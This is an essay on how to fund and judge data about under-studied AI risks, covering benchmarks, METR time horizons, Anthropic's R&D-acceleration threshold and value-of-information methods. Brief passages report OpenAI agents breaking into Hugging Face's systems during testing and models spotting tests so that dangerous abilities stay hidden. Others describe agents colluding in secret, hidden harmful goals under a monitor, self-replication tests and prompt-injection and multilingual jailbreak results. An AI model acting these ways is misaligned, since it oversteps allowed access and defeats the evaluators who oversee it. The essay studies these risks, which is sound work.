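# Funding research and data on neglected AI risks

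## What evaluation and risk data are, and what they are used for

Risk data are evidence about how likely or how severe a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is. They include test scores, experiments with human volunteers, records of how people use AI products, reports of accidents and misuse, and experts' forecasts. AI companies use them to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments use them to write rules, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

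The supply of data on AI risks is uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity. For risks that future systems may pose, it had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Even for well-documented harms, the data are incomplete. Cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are easy to find, but systematic data on how common and how damaging they are remain limited.

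An evaluation is the process of measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do, including the test conditions, the scoring and the reporting. A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can use to compare systems. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, draws much the same distinction in its call for proposals on capability testing. The distinction matters in practice because test conditions can change how well a model scores on the same tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, ran the same tasks on five models with two pieces of testing software, and two of the five did significantly better with one than with the other.

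### Kinds of risk data

Benchmark scores are usually the cheapest kind of data to collect. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of unpublished science questions at doctoral level. According to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recruited people with PhDs to answer them, and they scored 69.7%. That score is a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the tasks given to an AI system. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7%. Universities, nonprofits and companies all build benchmarks. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems all score near the top, and it can then no longer show further improvement.

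Many dangerous tasks involve more than answering a question, so evaluators also test agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They place the agent in a simulated environment, such as a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest tasks take people days. Government institutes in the UK and the US used Cybench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such institutes, nonprofits like METR, and AI companies run most agent tests.

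An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a risky task with and without help from an AI system. Companies and government institutes usually sponsor these studies, which need volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory. Suppose that 50 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with only the internet and 5 succeed, while 10 of another 50 succeed with the internet and an AI model. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24. The experimenters therefore cannot show that the model helps, but they also cannot rule out that it more than triples the success rate.

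Deployment data are records of how people use AI systems after release and how the systems behave. AI companies hold nearly all of these records because they are stored on the companies' servers. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have found, through their own security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

Incident data are records of cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Companies and victims write the first-hand records, and journalists and nonprofits collect what becomes public. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were being tested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's safety research effort rose markedly from the time of its response to that incident.

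Expert forecasts substitute for measurements that nobody can make yet. Universities and nonprofits usually gather them. For example, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is a pilot study of what might follow if AI systems sped up AI research. The answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey that Coefficient Giving cites, machine-learning experts' median date for automating all tasks was about seventy years earlier than their median date for automating all occupations, though the two questions sound nearly alike.

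### From measurement to forecast to decision

Risk data inform decisions in several steps. Someone repeats a measurement on successive AI systems, and a forecaster fits a trend to the results. A developer or regulator sets a threshold in advance, and a safeguard is triggered when a system crosses it or seems about to.

A trend needs a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. As the essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems several years away, because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough for them. METR's solution was to grade each task by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker, the staff fit a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as:

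P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. With β at 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about 35% of four-hour tasks and about 23% of eight-hour tasks. Fitting both h and β requires results on single tasks or groups of tasks. Most benchmarks have only an overall percentage public, so for these METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a β of about 0.6, the average from METR's own tasks.

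The horizons have grown exponentially with release date, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and guessed 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. But METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

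Thresholds are used in what Coefficient Giving and others call if-then commitments, in which a developer promises a specific action, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its system reaches a stated capability. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of the developer if the capability never arrives. The clearest example is in biology, where Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

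The result was less clear in a case from late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy that sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. It gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to details quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The threshold of 2 is near the middle of that range. It also covers only AI's contribution, and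 METR could attribute only "a majority" of the speed-up to AI. If AI accounted for two thirds of the increase, a doubling of the overall pace would mean that AI alone had raised it by a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold.

The same evidence supported different verdicts. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR, working from the private version of the same report, calculated 1.97 for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10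 November, "based on what we expect from future models". The company's document on its newest released model, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold.

Safeguards followed, but they should not be credited to the threshold. At the end of November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

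### When a risk has one measurement, or none

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Any fault in the measure therefore affects many forecasts.

The choice of tasks is one weak point. When METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. METR attributes the shifts in its estimates mainly to the new task set and to chance.

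The time humans take to complete each task is another source of uncertainty. METR had measured it for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis, carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This offers some reassurance to forecasters who need the growth rate, but not to regulators who want to set a threshold at, say, 40 hours.

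The task set also limits how long a time horizon can be measured reliably. METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in the summer of 2026. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continues for some capabilities. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

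A second, independent measurement can show what the first one misses. OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October; for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI systems can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is plainly right that there is a large gap. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. His claim that the gap is widening is harder to accept in full, because the same rough fit implies that the horizon doubles about every five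 months, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam relies on the horizon at 80% success, where he finds much slower growth, and a fit to two data points per month is too weak to show whether he is right.

Without measurements, forecasters have no trend to extend and no one can tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Decision-makers then face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. A test that is too easy is almost as unhelpful. A developer can rule out the danger if its model fails, but learns little if the model passes, because causing real harm takes more than the test required. Coefficient Giving therefore asks for evaluations that can "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that the model can cause serious harm. Even a hard test can mislead,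 because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

### Why too little of it exists

Published risk data are what economists call a public good. One person's use of the data leaves no less for others, and the producer can't easily charge for it. If a series of measurements costs $2 million and is worth $100,000 to each of 40 organisations, together they would gain $4 million, twice the cost. Yet none would pay for the series alone, and each does best by waiting for another to pay.

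Other organizations use evaluation data and tools for free. The research group Epoch AI takes the figures in its *METR Time Horizons* directly from METR's analysis. METR has replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano both issued new forecasts, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

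AI companies could afford to collect the data, and they already collect much of it in the course of business. Publishing it has a drawback for them, because competitors can read the results too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released internal measurements of the company's training progress. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted most of the evidence in METR's report that METR had found most informative.

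The public-good argument is stronger for some risk data than for others. Developers want to know how well their models write code, so coding tests have a commercial use and somebody will probably build them without a grant. A study of how much a model helps a novice handle a pathogen has no such market. The case for a government or philanthropic grant is stronger there, because the grant covers a cost that no single user would bear. Funding helps much less when the data already exist on a company's servers. A funder therefore has to identify which data are missing, how grants can produce them, and what to do about data that exist but are private.

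## What makes an area of AI risk under-studied

A risk is under-studied if there is less usable evidence on it than its importance and the cost of studying it would justify. Evidence is usable if it could change a forecast or a decision. Importance depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Cost matters because a moderate risk that one cheap experiment could clarify may deserve funding before a more serious one that would take a decade to study. The number of studies alone therefore doesn't show whether a risk is under-studied, since a few good studies may provide more usable evidence than thousands of weak ones.

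The definition covers all existing evidence, including what companies and governments don't share. A list of public research can have gaps for several reasons, which call for different responses.

| Reason for the gap | Sign | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Under-studied | Researchers have a workable method but have made little use of it | Pay for the research |
| Studied but unpublished | A company or government already has results | Seek access or publication |
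| Too hard to study yet | No existing method would give a trustworthy answer | Pay for better methods |
| Too new | The risk appeared recently and work on it is growing fast | Wait, or speed up work already under way |
| Rightly ignored | The harm is minor or remote, or no answer would change a decision | Leave the gap |

Publication dates help show whether a subject has few studies only because it is new. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 2 agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 by early 2026. A count in 2023 would have shown a gap that researchers were about to fill.

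It is hard to judge from outside how difficult an area is to study. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. More tests of the same kind would not close this gap, so a funder has to pay for new methods first.

Some gaps in AI safety data should stay empty because the results that would fill them would not measure safety. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether a small language model gives unsafe answers in six languages. One group of prompts asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba, so its failure to produce Yoruba lyrics did not show whether it was safe, and Gaikwad left that group out of the results.

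### What the coverage studies counted

A coverage study counts which risks a body of benchmarks or papers addresses. The largest by number of items, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), counts individual test questions in public benchmarks. It compares them with 13 capabilities (things a model may be able to do) and 9 propensities (things it may tend to do) from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The Code lists these for developers to consider when they assess large-scale risks.

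They then chose five benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six contain 194,955 questions, 115,700 of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which of the 22 categories each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled, the model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

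| Category (selected) | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (making up false information) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
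| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are easy to misread. Hallucination accounts for about 54% of all the questions. The figure of 61.6% is higher because Prandi and colleagues averaged the shares from the six benchmarks, which gives a benchmark of 790 questions the same weight as MMLU. A question can have several labels, so the averages for all 22 categories add up to about 136%. Although the paper describes the averages as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, its counts give 61.6% and 31.2% when divided by all the questions in each benchmark.

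In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers as research on safety or reliability. The total may count the safety papers twice, because the sample table lists 8,261 generative AI papers and 1,178 safety papers, which add up to 9,439. Safety papers make up 12% of the sample if the 8,261 excludes them and 14% if it includes them.

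They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 4% of all corporate generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic ones (217 of 3,578), counting each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. The proportion is higher among safety papers, at about a sixth. This is an estimate based on the researchers' figures for the share of papers on each topic that they classed as safety work.

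Companies and universities differ more in their mix of topics than in their totals. About 1.6% of corporate papers and 0.8% of academic papers dealt with accuracy, which includes hallucination and coding errors. For misinformation, the figures were 0.5% and 1.5%. This fits the argument that companies study problems whose solutions improve their products, but the corporate numbers are small (24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation).

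Two reviews from 2026 analysed whole benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how much their designers already knew about the risk. They found that 170 test for known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks researchers already understand, for instance by automatically generating attacks. Five cover problems that are familiar from other machine-learning research but rarely count as safety problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. In 143 of the 210, the model receives a single isolated prompt. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and say their numbers indicate only trends.

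Li and colleagues sorted their 40 agent benchmarks into ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks were mainly about interactions among several agents, the most for any risk, followed by seven on attacks on an agent's memory and six on loss of human control. Seven touched on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, but none was mainly about it. One author made the initial assignments and three language models flagged possible mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that this does not replace independent coding by a second person.

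In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each risk, rather than counting, and named questions that it leaves open. They could not say how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons, or whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered, because it focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A subject's absence from the report therefore doesn't show that research on it is adequate.

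### Why a low count does not prove neglect

The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* are probably right for the six benchmarks. The classifier made mistakes, but it would have had to miss every relevant question among nearly 195,000 to produce a false zero. The zeros are wrong for the field as a whole, because the six benchmarks include no specialised tests of dangerous capabilities. The paper's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a biosecurity test from SecureBio, which is not among the six. The paper also excluded coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although writing code is a large part of AI research.

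Specialised tests did exist. The catalogue by Li and colleagues includes RepliBench and SHADE-Arena, both from 2025. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether an agent can copy itself to other computers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent must pursue a hidden harmful goal while a monitor watches it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They are right that the public benchmarks companies cite most often cannot by themselves show that a model meets the Code. But they also make the broader claim that there are no established methods for detecting self-replication or automated AI research, which evidence from six general benchmarks cannot support.

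The paper counts have a similar problem. Strauss and colleagues covered eleven institutions, so work done only at nonprofits such as METR or at government institutes is missing. Their search terms for medicine were forms of "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", and a paper on how chatbots advise patients could easily contain none of them.

Even an accurate count of questions is a poor measure of how much information they provide. More than four fifths of the questions on hallucination came from MMLU, mostly because the classifier treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a made-up one. Another 738 came from TruthfulQA, whose designers wrote them to draw out common falsehoods, and Prandi and colleagues regard this small set as the more rigorous test.

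Statistics also limits the value of sheer numbers. For a model that fails on a proportion p of n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model fails half the time, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points with 17 questions, 3.6 points with 738, and 0.3 points with MMLU's 88,648. Going from 17 questions to 738 could change a decision, but going from 738 to 88,648 takes 120 times as many questions and would rarely matter. Adding questions also doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing.

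Adding a second benchmark may not help either if nobody knows which one is accurate. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found no agreement among the resulting safety rankings. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but two of them, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Essentially every attack in the AgentDojo sample succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none in the InjecAgent sample did. The researchers interpret the AgentDojo result as real vulnerability, but a scoring error in one of the two tests could also produce a reversal this complete. Until someone finds the cause, having both benchmarks may be less useful than having one good test of prompt injection.

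### How categories decide which gaps appear

The choice of categories can make the same risk look well covered or almost untouched. After labelling the questions, Prandi and colleagues combined the categories into four broad risks. "Harmful manipulation" had 88.2% coverage because it included questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, dealt directly with manipulation, persuasion or deception. Strauss and colleagues searched roughly 5,100 papers for work on persuasion, flattery, addictive design and related behaviour, and found about 22. None of them dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

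Automated labelling can also introduce errors. In Humanity's Last Exam, the classifier marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability. These similar counts suggest that it gave all three labels to the same large block of questions. It marked no questions in any other benchmark as testing harmful use. The paper presents the result as evidence that Humanity's Last Exam gives harmful use high priority, but it may only reflect how the classifier assigns labels.

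A count also cannot reveal a gap in a category that nobody listed. Gaikwad makes this argument about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. Every safety benchmark has a threat model, which is the set of harms, attacks and settings its designers chose in advance. Automated attackers search that set faster and more cheaply than people, but they cannot find what it omits. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population the designers had in mind and the population that uses the system.

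The argument draws on failures in other fields. For about two decades academic cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of security systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Because the calibration was sound for the people in the original sample, repeating it more precisely on similar people would not have exposed the error.

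Gaikwad's claim about automation is probably too strong as a general rule. Yu and colleagues cite research in which language models wrote the tests and found failures nobody had anticipated. But this research is one of only two such efforts among 210 benchmarks, and it does not show that a model could identify a harm specific to, say, rural Kenya.

### Three cases

*Bench-2-CoP* found no benchmark questions about automated AI research, but OpenAI and Anthropic both track it, and much of the most informative evidence is private. By the definition above, this risk is mainly studied but unpublished, and another public benchmark would not replace the companies' records. How to measure AI's contribution to research progress may still be under-studied. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not say precisely how much of the company's faster progress came from AI, so a better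 way to separate AI's contribution from other causes would be useful.

The case that a risk is under-studied is much stronger for harms in languages other than English. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and on machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model judged none of the 75 English replies unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%). The whole test, including the copyright prompts, took about two hours on a consumer machine.

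Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference. That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids the problem. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe replies, five, and the English replies to those five requests were all safe. If the two languages were equally likely to fail, the chance that all five unsafe replies would be in Tagalog is 1 in 32. The other four languages had seven or eight unsafe replies each, so chance is an even less likely explanation for their results. The labels are a larger source of doubt, because no native speaker checked whether the replies were unsafe.

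The experiment supports only part of Gaikwad's argument. The requests came from an English benchmark's list of harms, and an automated procedure found the failures, so the result concerns known harms that are missed in translation. Evidence of harms missing from the list has to come from people who know the setting. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African experts, which found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

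Developers can also add missing harms to their tests after users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this partly works, and notes that in 2023 another team got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests in non-English languages 79% of the time. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the harms developers hear about are skewed in the same direction as the tests.

Language is a good candidate for funding because the basic method is cheap, the published evidence is thin, and Li and colleagues found no agent benchmark that systematically compares safety judgements across languages and cultures. It is less clear how important the risk is today. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Companies may also have unreleased multilingual results.

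The evidence that interactions among many AI agents are under-studied is mixed. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions on them, but they are the largest group in the review of agent benchmarks. In ColludeBench, which simulates markets and other settings, secret collusion between agents reduced the gain to consumers from 79.3 to zero. In another benchmark, letting agents cooperate on social-media fraud roughly doubled their success. Small simulated experiments on collusion therefore no longer look neglected, and the lack of them in 2023 is better explained by how new the subject was.

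All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in isolated test environments and give the agents only a limited set of tools. None tests how one agent's mistake spreads through a group, or what happens when groups of agents work together for a long time in real deployments. Researchers could already simulate how mistakes spread, which makes this a plausible under-studied area. It is harder to establish whether the simulations would resemble real deployments without records from the companies that run those deployments.

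### What a better map would contain

A more useful map of the field would list questions that someone needs answered to make a decision. For example, "How far do practical obstacles still stop a novice who has expert AI advice?" is specific enough for a funder to ask what evidence exists and what would improve it, while "biological risk" is too broad. The open questions in the *International AI Safety Report* are closer to this form than the categories in any of the coverage studies.

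For each question, the map would bring together benchmarks, uplift studies, incident records and other evidence, and list the date, models, languages and test conditions for each. It would record where results conflict, as they do for prompt injection. It would also note whether a company is known to hold relevant data, even if outsiders can't see it, and give the likely reason for any gap. A funder who doesn't know the reason could pay for a benchmark when what's needed is a new method or access to existing results.

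The map would also need some estimate of importance, and existing benchmarks provide little help. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled justification. Frequency matters too. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, which were also about 119 times as common. Together, these figures imply roughly 800 times as many unrefused requests for sexual content as for self-harm. One unsafe reply about self-harm may still do far more damage than one about sexual content, so the map should show frequency and severity separately.

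Finally, somebody has to look for risks missing from existing catalogues. Gaikwad proposes judging evaluation programmes by how efficiently they search for known harms and how quickly they discover uncatalogued ones. Discovering new harms quickly requires a regular budget for evaluators who live and work in places unlike those where developers write the tests. Benchmark designers could help at almost no cost by stating which languages, countries and uses their tests leave out.

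## When more data is worth its cost

A gap in the evidence justifies paying for data only if the data could change what somebody does. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Calculating it requires a list of the available choices, a probability for each possible state of the world, and a payoff for each choice in each state.

The most that any study could be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the gain from learning the truth with certainty before choosing. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give the formula:

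EVPI = E_θ[max_d U(d, θ)] − max_d E_θ[U(d, θ)]

Here d is a choice, θ is the unknown facts, U(d, θ) is how good the outcome is, and E_θ is the probability-weighted average over θ. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ before making the best choice, while in the second, the decision-maker chooses using only present knowledge.

Real studies produce imperfect data, X. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing X before choosing:

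EVSI = E_X[max_d E_θ|X[U(d, θ)]] − max_d E_θ[U(d, θ)]

E_θ|X is the average after the decision-maker has used X to revise the probabilities. A study is worth funding if its EVSI exceeds its cost. The EVPI is easier to calculate and gives a first check, because a study that costs more than the EVPI cannot be worth doing.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 10 units would prevent the harm completely. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 without the safeguard and 10 with it. Without more data, the best choice is therefore to leave the safeguard out.

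With perfect information, the developer would pay for the safeguard only in the 5% of cases where the harm would otherwise occur. The expected cost would fall to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the EVPI is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Now suppose the developer can run a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it gives a warning for 80% of dangerous systems and no warning for 90% of safe ones. The safeguard costs 10, and 100 is lost if the harm occurs, so the safeguard is worth using whenever the chance of harm is above 10%.

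| Test result | Probability of this result | Chance of harm after it | Best choice | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135 | 0.04 / 0.135 = 29.6% | Safeguard | 0.135 × 10 = 1.35 |
| No warning | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.865 | 0.01 / 0.865 = 1.2% | No safeguard | 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 |

The expected cost with the test is 1.35 + 1.00 = 2.35, so the test is worth 5 − 2.35 = 2.65.

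A second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's, adds much less.

| Results of two tests | Probability | Chance of harm | Best choice | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warnings | 0.0415 | 77.1% | Safeguard | 0.415 |
| One warning | 0.187 | 8.6% | No safeguard | 1.600 |
| No warnings | 0.7715 | 0.3% | No safeguard | 0.200 |

With both tests, the expected cost is 2.215. Together they are worth 2.785, only 0.135 more than one test alone. The second test changes the developer's choice only if the first test gives a warning and the second does not. In that case, the chance of harm is 8.6%, so close to the 10% threshold that dropping the safeguard saves little.

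If the developer will release the system without the safeguard whatever the test shows, the test is worth nothing, because the expected cost is 5 with or without the test. The test is also worth nothing if the law already requires the safeguard. Even for a developer who is willing to act on the result, a weak test can be worth nothing. With 50% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a warning would raise the estimated chance of harm from 5% to 8.1%, which is not enough to justify buying the safeguard.

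### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, often use a simpler rule of thumb. They ask how large a problem is (importance), how much of it extra work would solve (tractability) and how little work others are already doing (neglectedness). A common version multiplies three ratios:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

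The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar increases a small field's funding by a larger percentage than a big field's.

The rule often agrees with the value of information. In the worked example, the first test is worth about twenty times as much as the second, and such drops make neglected subjects attractive. But a severe, tractable and neglected risk can score highly even when the information is worth nothing because no answer would change anyone's plans. An important decision can also depend on a crowded subject that scores badly. Prompt injection already has several benchmarks, for example, but finding out why AgentDojo and InjecAgent give conflicting results could be worth a lot to a company deciding whether to release an agent.

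The first study of a neglected risk can also be worth less than the second. Suppose the harm in the example has a 1% chance instead of 5%. One warning raises the chance to 7.5%, which is still below the threshold, so one test is worth nothing. Two warnings raise it to 39%, so the pair of tests is worth 0.48. A funder who paid for one small study of each of twenty neglected risks might find every result too weak to act on.

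A funder can apply the rule of thumb to whole fields without modelling a decision, so it is reasonable for choosing between, say, biological and cyber risks. It is a poor guide to which study to fund within either field, because it doesn't account for how the result would be used.

### How health research ranks studies

Health economists have the most experience with these calculations. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* credits Claxton with first proposing the method in their field, and describes it as well established in Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds research on treatments. The usual argument, which Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, is that a health system with a fixed budget loses health elsewhere when it pays for the wrong treatment, so evidence that prevents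 the mistake has a measurable value. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, produced both their report and the one by Rothery and colleagues.

One recent application concerns a service that checks whether patients recorded as allergic to penicillin really are. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a further trial to the 79,877 patients whom the decision would affect over ten years. A trial of 1,267 people would cost £2.37 million. Its value net of that cost would be £17.2 million if it recorded only clinical outcomes, and £241.5 million if it also recorded costs and quality of life. The number of participants would matter far less, since the best size, 840 people, would raise the net value only from £241.5 million to £241.7 million.

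*Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* examined another case, tests for sudden kidney injury. Perfect information about everything in the model would be worth about £66 million over ten years. Data on how often patients suffer various outcomes without the new test accounted for up to £19.29 million, and data on costs for up to £8.98 million. More data on quality of life were worth £0, because no plausible result would have changed the choice of test. A funder therefore can't tell from the type of data alone which data to buy.

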